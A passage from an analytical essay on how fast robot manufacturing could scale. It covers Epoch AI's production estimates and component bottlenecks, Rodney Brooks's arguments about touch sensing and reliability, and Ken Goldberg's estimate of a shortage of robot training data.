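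## Epoch AI: how fast robots can be manufactured

Forethought and Binder mostly use data on whole industries to estimate how fast machines could multiply, treating robots as one more product with a price. Denain and Rivière instead count factories and parts in their April 2026 report for Epoch AI. They examine how quickly companies could make robots if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, making demand for them almost unlimited.

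This question concerns only the production lag. Denain and Rivière don't predict when robots will become that capable. They assume that ordinary human managers and engineers run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots.

### How many robots companies make now

The report covers five kinds of robot:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
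| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. The arms work mainly in car and electronics factories, which were already buying them in large numbers in the 1990s.

Humanoids have the fastest growth but the least reliable trend. The trend starts from a tiny base, and demand for humanoids in research and marketing could run out long before they are good enough for factory work. Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more, because companies buy quadrupeds for inspection and security work. Chinese manufacturers have also cut quadruped prices to as little as $1,600, more than 90 percent below those of the American company Boston Dynamics.

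If all these trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids and 312 million drones in 2031. The report doesn't state whether these are totals of robots ever made, but they seem to be, because drone production, doubling every 33 months, would reach only about 73 million a year by then.

Humanoid production has kept growing quickly in 2026, but estimates vary widely. For the first half of the year, the firm Smart Analytics Global estimated 19,100 shipments, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000, and the market researcher IDC put the figure at nearly 25,000 (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite a Chinese industry report that gives over 40,000 for China alone. The firms may define humanoids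 differently.

It is safer to follow one firm's counts over time. Counterpoint counted 16,000 humanoid robots for 2025, the same as Epoch's estimate, and expects over 50,000 in 2026. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that the total had passed 38,000 by September, with more than 16,000 in the third quarter. Counterpoint's forecast implies tripling in a year, or doubling about every seven months, which is only slightly slower than before.

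### Who buys humanoids

Few of these robots are replacing workers. In 2025, over 85 percent went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours, according to IDC (2026). Counterpoint Research found that more than 60 percent still went to entertainment, research and the production of training data in the first half of 2026. Another 19 percent went to service and guidance, such as in unstaffed pharmacies, 13 percent to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics. So factories and warehouses around the world received about 4,000 humanoids in six months.

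That share would have to rise very quickly to match an earlier forecast. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72 percent of humanoids in 2027. It also predicted that total installations would pass 100,000 by 2027, which now looks easy. The firm seems to have been right about how many humanoids people would buy but too optimistic about how soon buyers would put them to work.

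Prices are also hard to interpret. Smart Analytics Global expects revenue of about $1.6 billion from nearly 60,000 humanoids in 2026, or roughly $27,000 each. In 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, put the cost at about $100,000. Much of the difference may be size, since many of the robots sold this year are small models for shows and laboratories, which could not do a builder's job at any price. Todd assumes that costs fall by 20 percent each time production doubles, as they did for solar energy. Ten doublings would then cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $11,000:

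$100,000 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ $10,700

### What happened in past emergencies

Denain and Rivière look at wars to see how much a sudden rise in demand could speed up production. The table gives each year's output as a multiple of the previous year's, before and after the shock. The last column is the second multiple divided by the first.

| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
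| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Epoch AI settles on a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out rubber and drones. Rubber production grew so fast partly because it started from almost nothing. Even with government money and wartime urgency, the industry took four years to build.

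Denain and Rivière then imagine that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when companies are making about 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling that every nine months. Doubling every nine months means growing 2.5-fold a year. The shock would raise this to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold, so after three years:

200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million a year

200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million a year

Epoch AI gives a range of 10 to 30 million humanoids a year. The starting point of 200,000 a year still looks reasonable, because production would reach it on time if it doubled every ten months from now on. The top of the range is harder to accept, because it requires output to grow 5.5-fold a year for three years, and none of the six products grew that fast. If humanoid production grew at the rate of synthetic rubber, the fastest of the six, it would reach about 20 million a year.

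On the other hand, a robot that could do most manual jobs would be worth far more to investors than tanks or shells. But unlike investors, governments at war can order companies to change what they make. Denain and Rivière say they don't know whether estimates based on the wartime cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

### Building the factories

Denain and Rivière think a Chinese company with unlimited money could build and equip a robot factory in six to nine months, although 10 to 12 months is normal. Tesla's factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. A new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries, but companies there could convert car plants in six to ten months. Ford converted its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

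China also starts far ahead in producing humanoid robots. Chinese companies shipped more than 97 percent of humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Smart Analytics Global. Tesla and its American rival Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). If capable robots arrived soon, the production lag would probably be shorter in China than in the West.

To estimate how many factories the world would need, Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, Agility's 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory in the United States. Agility aims to make 10,000 robots a year there. Denain and Rivière assume it will make 60 percent of that, or 0.09 robots per square foot a year. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, which they compare to 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, which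 supports AI 2027's assumption that a robot takes up about as much of a factory's capacity as a car.

RoboFab is a weak basis for this because it currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. The Chinese company AgiBot had made 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

The workforce estimate is even less certain. Denain and Rivière suggest 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, judging from battery and car plants. But Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and at the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Large factories should need fewer people per robot, and even 800,000 would be easy to find if AGI had just put millions of office workers out of work. Most of the jobs need little training, and companies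 could train people while the factories were being built.

### Why reducers limit production

Factories also need parts, and most are plentiful. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, so a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them. The scarcest part is the reducer, a precision gearbox between a motor and a joint, and a humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. The reducer makes the joint turn more slowly and with more force, like a low gear on a bicycle, so a small motor can lift a heavy leg.

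The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, the type used in thighs, and Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid has six:

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, give the same answer, with two million made a year and four in each robot. Other parts would run out later:

| Part | Humanoids a year that today's supply allows |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
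| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers (wrists and fingers) | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

The true limit is lower, because these figures assume that humanoid makers get every reducer in the world and other customers get none.

The limit was about 30 times humanoid output in 2025 but is only about ten times output in 2026. If production kept doubling every seven months, it would reach 500,000 a year around mid-2028. Market forecasters expect much slower growth. IDC expects 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and Morgan Stanley expects Chinese shipments of 446,000 that year, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Since Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock, these forecasters must think that demand will limit production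 before the supply of reducers does.

Reducers are also much easier to make than computer chips, because they need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are already expanding aggressively and accepting lower profits than the established Japanese ones. Denain and Rivière think that after a demand shock, reducer output could grow 10-fold to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

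That range depends on what hands the robots have. Tesla's latest Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand. If other companies copied it, each robot could need three times as many reducers, including tiny ones that existing suppliers may not be able to make in large numbers. Denain and Rivière point out that warehouses and light manufacturing don't need such hands, and that better software has already let robots do precise work with simple grippers. If Binder is right that grippers are good enough for most industry, robots will be quicker to manufacture as well as easier to design. Robots that need more dexterous hands, such as those for nursing homes, might be delayed until suppliers can make more reducers.

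### Output by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits into estimates of how many robots a year the world could be making by the end of 2030, if the shock came at the end of 2027:

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

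The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million suggested by the wartime cases, mainly because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of full-speed growth. Drone makers wouldn't have to wait for new factories, since Ukrainians began making drones in small workshops and reached millions a year. Governments could therefore have vast numbers of drones well before they had many humanoids.

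The date of the shock is only an illustration. If capable robots arrived in 2030 instead, and companies were already making IDC's 510,000 humanoids a year, annual production would start two and a half times higher, saving roughly a year of growth.

### Why AI 2027's figure is higher

AI 2027 has robot production reaching a million a month at the end of 2028, equivalent to 12 million a year. That is slightly above the range Denain and Rivière call plausible for humanoids, and it comes two years earlier, although the scenario's superintelligence arrives at the same time as Epoch's demand shock. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore expect production to reach a slightly higher rate in one year than Epoch expects in three.

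The two forecasts don't contradict each other, because AI 2027 includes superintelligent managers and robots that help build the next factories, which Epoch leaves out. AI 2027's robots also come in many kinds, some presumably easier to make than humanoids. The remaining disagreement is over how much of the delay better management could remove. Kokotajlo commented on Epoch's report before it came out.

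Some of the time it takes to build a factory can clearly be cut, since a Chinese factory takes less than half as long to build as a Western one, and both have human managers. A commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs* makes a similar point about rockets: SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as Blue Origin, though both face the same bottlenecks. The commenter guesses that companies could be making a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence.

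But AI 2027 needs superintelligence to improve on the best human performance as well as the average. The scenario assumes that the whole industrial conversion happens five times as fast. With that speedup, converting an American car plant would take five to nine weeks. Twelve million humanoids would also need about 24 times today's supply of planetary reducers. Denain and Rivière think an increase that large is possible in three years. To do it in one, superintelligence would probably have to design robots that need far fewer of these parts, which may be possible, or build gear-cutting machines much faster than anyone does now. Three years looks too slow for a world with superintelligence, but a million robots a month after one year still looks optimistic.

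### Replacing a billion workers

Even ten million robots a year is small compared with the world's workforce. Here is an invented example. Suppose a billion manual workers are to be replaced, and each robot does the work of three:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 333 million robots

At a steady ten million a year, making about 330 million robots would take 33 years. If output doubled every year from that level, factories would make 310 million in the first five years (10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 million) and finish the rest a few weeks later.

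| Output in the first year | No growth | Doubles every two years | Doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 167 years | 12 years | 7.4 years |
| 10 million | 33 years | 7.8 years | 5.1 years |

Without growth in production, robots might never replace everyone. If each robot lasted ten years, making ten million a year would sustain only 100 million robots, because after that every new one would replace one that had worn out.

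If output doubles every year, starting with five times as many robots saves only a little over two years. What happens after 2030 therefore matters more than which of Epoch's two estimates is right, but Epoch's report stops at 2030. Making 160 million humanoids a year would take about 320 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Human builders might eventually build that many, but probably not fast enough to double output every year, so the five-year figure depends on robots doing much of the construction.

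If they did, replacing the billion workers would take about eight years from the shock: three to reach ten million robots a year and five more to make the rest. That would be a middle gap if capable robots arrived with AGI, and a longer one if they arrived later. Asterisk's discussion gives a slower estimate of 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots.

The assumption that one robot replaces three workers is optimistic for today's robots. Epoch AI found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, though they could work 20 hours a day. That is 140 hours a week, or 3.5 times a person's 40. A robot three times slower than a person would therefore replace about 1.2 workers, and one ten times slower would replace about a third of a worker. The world would need roughly 860 million of the faster robots or 2.9 billion of the slower ones. If output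 started at ten million a year and doubled annually, making them would take 6.4 or 8.2 years, instead of 5.1. At a constant ten million a year, it would take 86 or 286 years.

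## Rodney Brooks: robots without a sense of touch

Epoch AI's estimates begin once robots can do most manual work. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks today's humanoids will never reach that point, because their makers train them mainly on video and leave out touch.

Brooks used to run MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, and one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. He began building humanoids in 1992. According to Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, a colleague calls the current humanoid craze "kind of his fault". Brooks's latest company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled robots for warehouses, so he would gain if customers lost interest in legged robots.

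### Why touch is different from speech and pictures

Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* starts with the sales pitch that humanoids will take over existing jobs without anyone having to redesign the work. To do that, they must handle objects as well as people do. Companies hope to achieve this with end-to-end learning, in which a neural network learns from examples without engineers programming the individual steps. This has worked very well for speech, images and text.

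Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a form that suited the problem:

| Data | How engineers prepare it | Where the method came from |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Cut the sound into pieces of about 25 milliseconds and split each into frequency bands | Telephone engineers' work on which parts of a voice listeners need |
| Images | Arrange the pixels in a grid and use a network that recognises a cat wherever it appears | Studies of vision in cats and monkeys |
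| Text | Split it into about 50,000 words and parts of words, and turn each into a list of numbers | Writing, which already divides language into symbols |

Nobody has done the same for touch. People have long been able to record and send sounds and pictures, but they have never had a way to store a touch and play it back. So engineers don't know which parts of the signal a robot needs.

Most companies aren't collecting touch data. In 2025 Figure announced that it would train its robots on first-person video of people, and Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts. Teleoperation records a little more, but the operator feels hardly any of what the robot touches.

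Brooks also thinks the companies are training their systems to learn the wrong thing. The systems learn a *policy*, a rule that turns what the sensors detect now into the next movement. People seem instead to follow a plan, such as finding the keys and then turning them the right way round, and adjust it by touch as they go.

The comparison with speech and text is open to doubt. Splitting text into pieces is fairly light preparation. One commenter on the essay also pointed out that sceptics used to argue, similarly, that machines could never master words without experience of the things those words describe. Brooks admits that the success of language models astonished him too.

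His conclusion is also narrower than the essay's title suggests. When another commenter proposed other kinds of sensor, Brooks replied that he had no argument against them, only against relying on ordinary cameras. A company could therefore accept everything he wrote and add touch sensors to its robots.

### How much people rely on touch

Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb from an anaesthetic, and she fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it round, and takes four times as long.

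The hand has 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. The four types differ in how large an area they cover and whether they respond to steady pressure or to changes. One kind of nerve ending picks up the vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense stretch and force, and the woman in the video still had this information.

A roboticist who signed his comment "Oliver" drew a different lesson from the videos. The woman had relied on touch all her life, yet she needed only about 20 seconds to find a way of managing without it. He expected that with practice she would become about as good as before. His own laboratory has built soft robot hands that handle objects robustly with no sensors at all, because the material adapts to the object's shape. (He still agreed with Brooks's overall argument about humanoids.)

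Another commenter mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and well below what factory work or nursing requires. She couldn't, for example, reach into a bag and find the right object without looking. This is a good answer to companies that promise robots for every existing job, but a weaker one to Binder, because he wants to change the jobs, and his examples are amputees who do farm work and welding with hooks.

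Robots have also done fairly precise work since Brooks wrote. His essay quotes an estimate that robots trained by demonstration were accurate to between one and three centimetres. In March 2026, according to Understanding AI, a two-armed robot made by Generalist put a phone into its box and took it out again at a trade fair. A phone box leaves much less room for error than three centimetres. Another company's robots managed ten of the fifteen household tasks Brooks had recommended as a test, though they succeeded only about half the time.

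### Experiments with touch sensors

Several experiments from late 2026 tested how much touch helps. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, put cheap touch pads on the two fingers of a simple gripper. For each task, they trained the same learning system on the same 200 or so demonstrations, with and without touch and with and without a camera on the robot's wrist. Every version also had cameras with a wider view. The table gives the share of 60 attempts that succeeded:

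| Task | Wide-view cameras only | With wrist camera | With touch | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Plug in a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Touch helped most where cameras couldn't see what was happening, as Brooks would expect. It made no difference when the robot placed a rigid block in a box. The experiment used only one type of robot and one training run for each version, so the smaller differences may be noise, but a rise from 22 to 82 percent is hard to attribute to chance.

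The way Yang and colleagues processed the touch data counts against Brooks, because the data were useful without the special preparation he thinks they need. They turned each pad's pressure readings into a small grey picture and fed it to the same kind of network that processed the camera images, which other researchers had originally trained on photographs. Each pad measured pressure at only 512 points, about half the number of receptors in a human fingertip.

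Other results are mixed. In *ContactBench 1.0*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared camera-only systems with versions that also had touch on six tasks, and found that touch brought no meaningful improvement. They suspect that the sensors covered too little of the robot and that the systems had trouble turning sensor data into the right action. The second problem resembles Brooks's complaint about learning the wrong thing. By contrast, the system in *SimpleTouch* (2026) succeeded 77.5 percent of the time across six tasks after only 50 demonstrations of each. Its success rate was almost 11 percentage points higher than that of a rival trained beforehand on a large amount of touch data. If that result holds more widely, the lack of an archive of recorded touch may not be such a serious obstacle.

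Robots may not need touch sensors once they are at work. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), researchers trained one system with touch, then trained a second, which had only cameras, to imitate it. The second system succeeded on 72.5 percent of attempts at four real tasks, compared with 50 percent for a camera-only system trained without this help. Companies could then put delicate sensors on a few training robots and leave them off the ones they sell. The sensors are also improving. ARIA's *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026) describes fingertips that two British companies are developing to detect when an object, such as a medicine bottle, begins to slide.

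These experiments support Brooks's claim that touch matters for some tasks, but they make it less likely that a lack of touch will hold robots back for decades. He was writing about companies that ignored touch, and a year later researchers were getting large gains from cheap touch-sensing pads. But a robot that succeeds at inserting a plug only half the time is still too unreliable to be useful to an employer.

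### Three forecasts and a ten-year rule

Brooks's essay contains three forecasts that are easy to confuse:

| What might happen | Brooks's forecast in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Humanoids do people's manual jobs just as well and more cheaply | Expecting this "any time within decades" is "pure fantasy thinking" |
| A company first makes a profit from using humanoids with even minimal dexterity | More than ten years away, so after September 2035 |
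| There are plenty of robots that people call humanoids | Within 15 years, so by about 2040, but they will look like neither today's humanoids nor people |

The robots in Brooks's third forecast will have wheels. Some will have one arm or three, many will have two-fingered grippers or suction cups, and some will have eyes in their hands. Brooks expects the meaning of "humanoid" to broaden to include them all, which makes the second forecast hard to check. If a wheeled robot with grippers earns a profit in 2032, its makers will probably call it a humanoid, and Brooks could say it isn't the kind he meant.

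If we again assume, for illustration, that AGI arrives in late 2029, the first profitable humanoids would follow at least about six years later. That would be a middle gap, if the gap depends on humanoids. If "decades" means at least two, humanoids that can fully replace people would arrive in 2045 at the earliest, which would make the gap long.

The ten years in the second forecast come from a rule that Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, had published in 2024. After a laboratory demonstration, he wrote, a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement before it is cheap and works 99.9 percent of the time. Each further nine takes another ten years. For a robot that does 1,000 tasks a day, the rule implies:

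| Years after the demonstration | Reliability | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | One a day |
| 20 | 99.99% | One every 10 days |
| 30 | 99.999% | One every 100 days |

In 2025 Brooks thought no laboratory had yet demonstrated real dexterity, so the ten years had not begun. If the first convincing demonstration came in 2028, his rule would put the first dependable products in 2038.

Brooks says the delay occurs because graduate students help a robot through its demonstrations, while a customer has nobody to help when it fails after thousands of attempts. AGI might provide that help, since an AI that understood the robot as well as its designers do could monitor every machine, diagnose failures and send each fix to the others. But it couldn't pick up a fallen robot, and faults caused by wear would still take almost as long to appear. Still, Brooks drew his rule from decades in which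 people did all the engineering, so it is more reliable for the years before AGI than for the years after.

The same is true of the longer timescales Brooks set out in August 2026 in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He thinks software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, hardware longer, and reshaping the world economy over 50 years. His examples include sailing ships, electricity and shipping containers, none of which could help build more of themselves. Smartphones are an exception, since they went from a novelty to billions of users in about a decade.

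In January 2026, Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, repeated his forecast that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he added that it might still improve markedly by then. In mid-2026, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, kept his old forecast that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040. He also declared early that he had been right to predict that before 2028 no robot would be able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He had not seen a reliable demonstration of even one.

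Brooks has scored his predictions every year since 2018 and considers himself slightly too optimistic overall. But most of his predictions give only an earliest date, so they count as correct no matter how late the event happens. His record is therefore some evidence that robots won't arrive sooner than he expects, but little evidence of how much later they will arrive. It also covers a period when AI did hardly any robotics research.

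### Why large walking robots are dangerous

Brooks has a separate safety objection to legs. When people walk, their tendons store energy at each step, like springs. Most humanoids are stiff and stay upright with powerful motors. When such a robot starts to lose its balance, the motors quickly put a lot of energy into its legs. That energy goes into the ground if the robot recovers, but if it falls, its metal legs swing fast through the air and may hit someone.

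Small humanoids seem safe, but the danger grows quickly with size. If every length is multiplied by *s*, volume and mass grow by *s*³. A limb moving at the same speed therefore carries *s*³ times the energy, which is eight times as much for a robot twice as tall. Brooks adds that the true figure could be higher, because the strength of a leg grows only as *s*², so a bigger robot may need proportionally thicker and heavier legs. Even without thicker legs, the energy released when the whole robot topples grows faster than *s*³, because a taller robot also has further to fall:

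energy of a fall = mass × gravity × height ∝ *s*³ × *s* = *s*⁴

| Height compared with a small robot | Energy of a limb at the same speed | Energy of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 5.1 times |
| 2 times | 8 times | 16 times |

Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size robot while it walks. Many companies are reducing the danger by making robots lighter than this scaling implies. But a light robot can't carry much, and an elderly person can't safely lean on it.

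Factory robots have a red button that cuts the power to their motors, but this doesn't solve the problem for a balancing robot, which falls over without power. One commenter suggested that a robot could cut its own power when it senses a fall. Brooks answered that the legs would already be moving, "like an axe falling on you". But he thinks engineers might invent something better. His earlier company made a two-armed robot whose motors acted as brakes when the power went off, so the arms came down slowly.

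The reports from 2026 mostly support him. Agility still keeps its working humanoids in enclosures away from people, according to Understanding AI, although it plans to operate them outside the enclosures soon and have them slow down or stop when someone comes near. The company 1X has made its home robot light and slightly yielding and calls it "uniquely safe", but families with young children can't join its trials.

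Legged robots also overheat. In 2025, researchers who built a system for controlling a humanoid remotely found that its motors got too hot after 5 to 10 minutes, and that the robot shut down and collapsed if it kept going. The G1, a popular humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, could once carry a couple of kilograms for about 5 minutes before it needed 30 to 60 minutes of rest. Operators now get 5 to 15 minutes of work for every 10 minutes of rest. That raises its working time from about a tenth of the day to between a third and three-fifths. But even without stops for charging, this is only 8 to 14 hours a day, well short of the 20 hours in Epoch AI's comparison with human workers. The G1 is a cheap model, so robots with better motors may already work for much longer.

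Some of Brooks's other complaints are out of date. In January 2026 he said that humanoids couldn't recharge themselves, but Scientific American had already described one from the Chinese company UBTECH that swaps its own battery.

### If robots don't need human hands

Brooks argues mostly against the promise that humanoids will do every manual job exactly as people do it now. That promise still looks far-fetched for this decade. But the gap between cognitive and physical automation could end even if the promise isn't kept, if Binder is right that companies can redesign most production around robots with crude hands.

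Brooks partly agrees. In his January scorecard he noted that suction grippers had become much better at picking objects out of jumbled piles, and that they might be trained with cameras alone. He suggested that "the new dexterity may turn out to be special purpose", with different machines for fruit, clothing or small mechanical parts. An industry without human workers could consist largely of such machines, so his forecast that humanoids will take decades gives little reason to expect a long gap in manufacturing.

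His safety argument also matters less there. A robot that falls over in a factory with no workers can damage equipment but can't hurt anyone, and most factory robots can have wheels or be bolted to the floor. The danger is greatest while people and robots share the building, so it could slow the first stages of automation more than the last. Building sites are harder, because wheels work poorly on stairs and rough ground.

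Touch remains important for work done out of sight, such as plugging in a connector behind a panel. Binder also expects this to be among the last production tasks that machines learn. Touch matters even more in nursing, where a robot would have to feel how hard it was gripping someone's arm. Redesigning the building would help with some of that work, but the robot would still be handling a fragile patient.

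The ten-year rule holds up best because it applies to grippers and suction cups as much as to hands. A company still has to find out how its machine fails before customers can depend on it. But much of that time has already passed for simple grippers, which factories have used for decades. Companies now have to prove that the AI controlling them is reliable.

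## Ken Goldberg: the shortage of robot training data

Brooks thinks robotics companies collect the wrong kind of data, and Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist who moderated the Hangzhou debate about humanoids, thinks they have far too little. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a modern vision-language model. The largest set of robot data he knew of amounted to about one year. Many people and robots working in parallel took most of a year to collect it, so at that rate a robot with as much training data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

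Goldberg doesn't offer this as a forecast. He expects that enough data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and he hopes to live to see them, but he gives no date. He spends much of his essay proposing a way to close the gap. He repeated the argument in a January 2026 interview, Goldberg and Euchner's *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*.

In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Goldberg explained why movement might require even more examples than language. A sentence is a single sequence of words, and English speakers typically use about 20,000 different words. An object in space can move in six independent ways, three for position and three for rotation, and a hand with fingers can move in about 20. The number of possible movements grows exponentially with the number of independent ways to move.

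But the number of possible sentences also grows exponentially, with their length. If each of a hand's 20 joints could take 100 positions, the hand would have 10⁴⁰ possible poses, which is fewer than the number of ten-word strings:

20,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴³

A movement is a series of poses, so there are vastly more possible movements than poses. But most possible movements are useless, just as most strings of words are nonsense, so we can't use the number of possible movements to work out how many examples a robot needs.

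### Where robot data comes from

Goldberg describes four sources of robot training data. One is teleoperation, in which a person controls every motion of a robot as it repeatedly performs a task such as folding a towel. The recordings contain exactly what a robot has to learn, because they combine video with the position of every motor. But each hour of data requires a robot and at least an hour of a skilled person's time.

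Simulation is much cheaper, and Goldberg agrees that it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. A walking robot mostly touches the ground with its feet and can often correct a small error at the next step. A simulator's mistakes about friction and soft materials matter more when a robot handles objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can make it drop a glass of water.

Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone has 35,000 years of video, over a third of the data he thinks robots are missing. But video shows a hand in two dimensions, without the exact position of each finger in space, and he doesn't expect computer vision to recover those positions precisely in the foreseeable future.

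Robots that are already at work could also record data, but most of them repeat the same weld or coat of paint, and companies save little of what they record. General-purpose robots would produce much more varied data, but they don't exist yet. Goldberg proposes starting with robots that do one fairly varied job and using their data to help them learn related jobs. Where learning isn't reliable enough, engineers would use conventional methods, such as calculating a safe path for the arm, and test each part of the system separately.

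His examples are Waymo's driverless taxis and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Ambi's machines sorted over 100 million parcels in four years and recorded 22 years' worth of data. They still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and human operators help.

Ambi's collection is 22 times the size of the one in Goldberg's comparison, but data from sorting parcels is unlikely to teach a robot to cook dinner. Variety matters as well as quantity. Ai, Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models to control robots, tested this in *π0.7*. They trained one version of their π0.7 model without the most varied fifth of their robot data and another without a random fifth. Leaving out the varied data made the robot much worse at unfamiliar tasks, while leaving out the random fifth did far less harm.

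Companies also use a source that Goldberg's list leaves out: people who do ordinary work while wearing gloves with sensors or holding robot-style grippers. Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, from another company that builds models for robots, rates the options like this:

| Source | Similarity to the robot | Variety | Ease of collecting more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High | Low | Low |
| Handheld grippers | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
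| First-person video | Low | High | High |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High |

### How fast the gap could close

The 100,000-year figure assumes that companies never collect data any faster. The table shows when they would have enough if they collected one year of data in the first year and then increased the amount each year. The last column shows the result if robots need only a hundredth as much data as Goldberg's comparison suggests.

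| Yearly growth in collection | Total passes 100,000 years | Total passes 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 100,000 | Year 1,000 |
| Doubles | Year 17 | Year 10 |
| Triples | Year 12 | Year 7 |
| Grows tenfold | Year 6 | Year 4 |

If 2025 was the first year, companies would reach 100,000 years of data in 2041 if collection doubled every year, and in 2030 if it grew tenfold every year. If AGI arrives in late 2029, as in the earlier illustrations, reaching that total in 2041 implies a middle gap, while reaching it in 2030 allows a short one. So the size of the shortage in 2025 matters less than how fast collection grows and how much data robots need.

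Collections of data recorded from people have grown very fast. In April 2026 Generalist, the company whose robot packed a phone at a trade fair, announced that it had over half a million hours of data from people wearing cheap recording devices. According to *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*, a blog post by the vendor Labellerr, the company Build AI released about a million hours of first-person video that month, up from 10,000 hours in November 2025. One person recording nonstop would need about 57 years to produce the first collection and 114 years to produce the second.

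A hundredfold increase in five months can't continue for long, but it wouldn't have to. Goldberg's 100,000 years are 876 million hours. Suppose that employees wear recording devices for 2,000 working hours a year:

876,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 438,000 workers

Half a million people could record that much in less than a year. If AI is already directing manual workers through cameras, as in AI 2027, much of this data would be a by-product of their work, though it would still need checking. Skild AI spends three dollars on quality control for every dollar it spends on collection, so if recording cost $10 an hour, recording and checking it all would cost about $35 billion. That is a lot of money, but not enough to delay robots by decades.

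### Whether robots can learn from recordings of people

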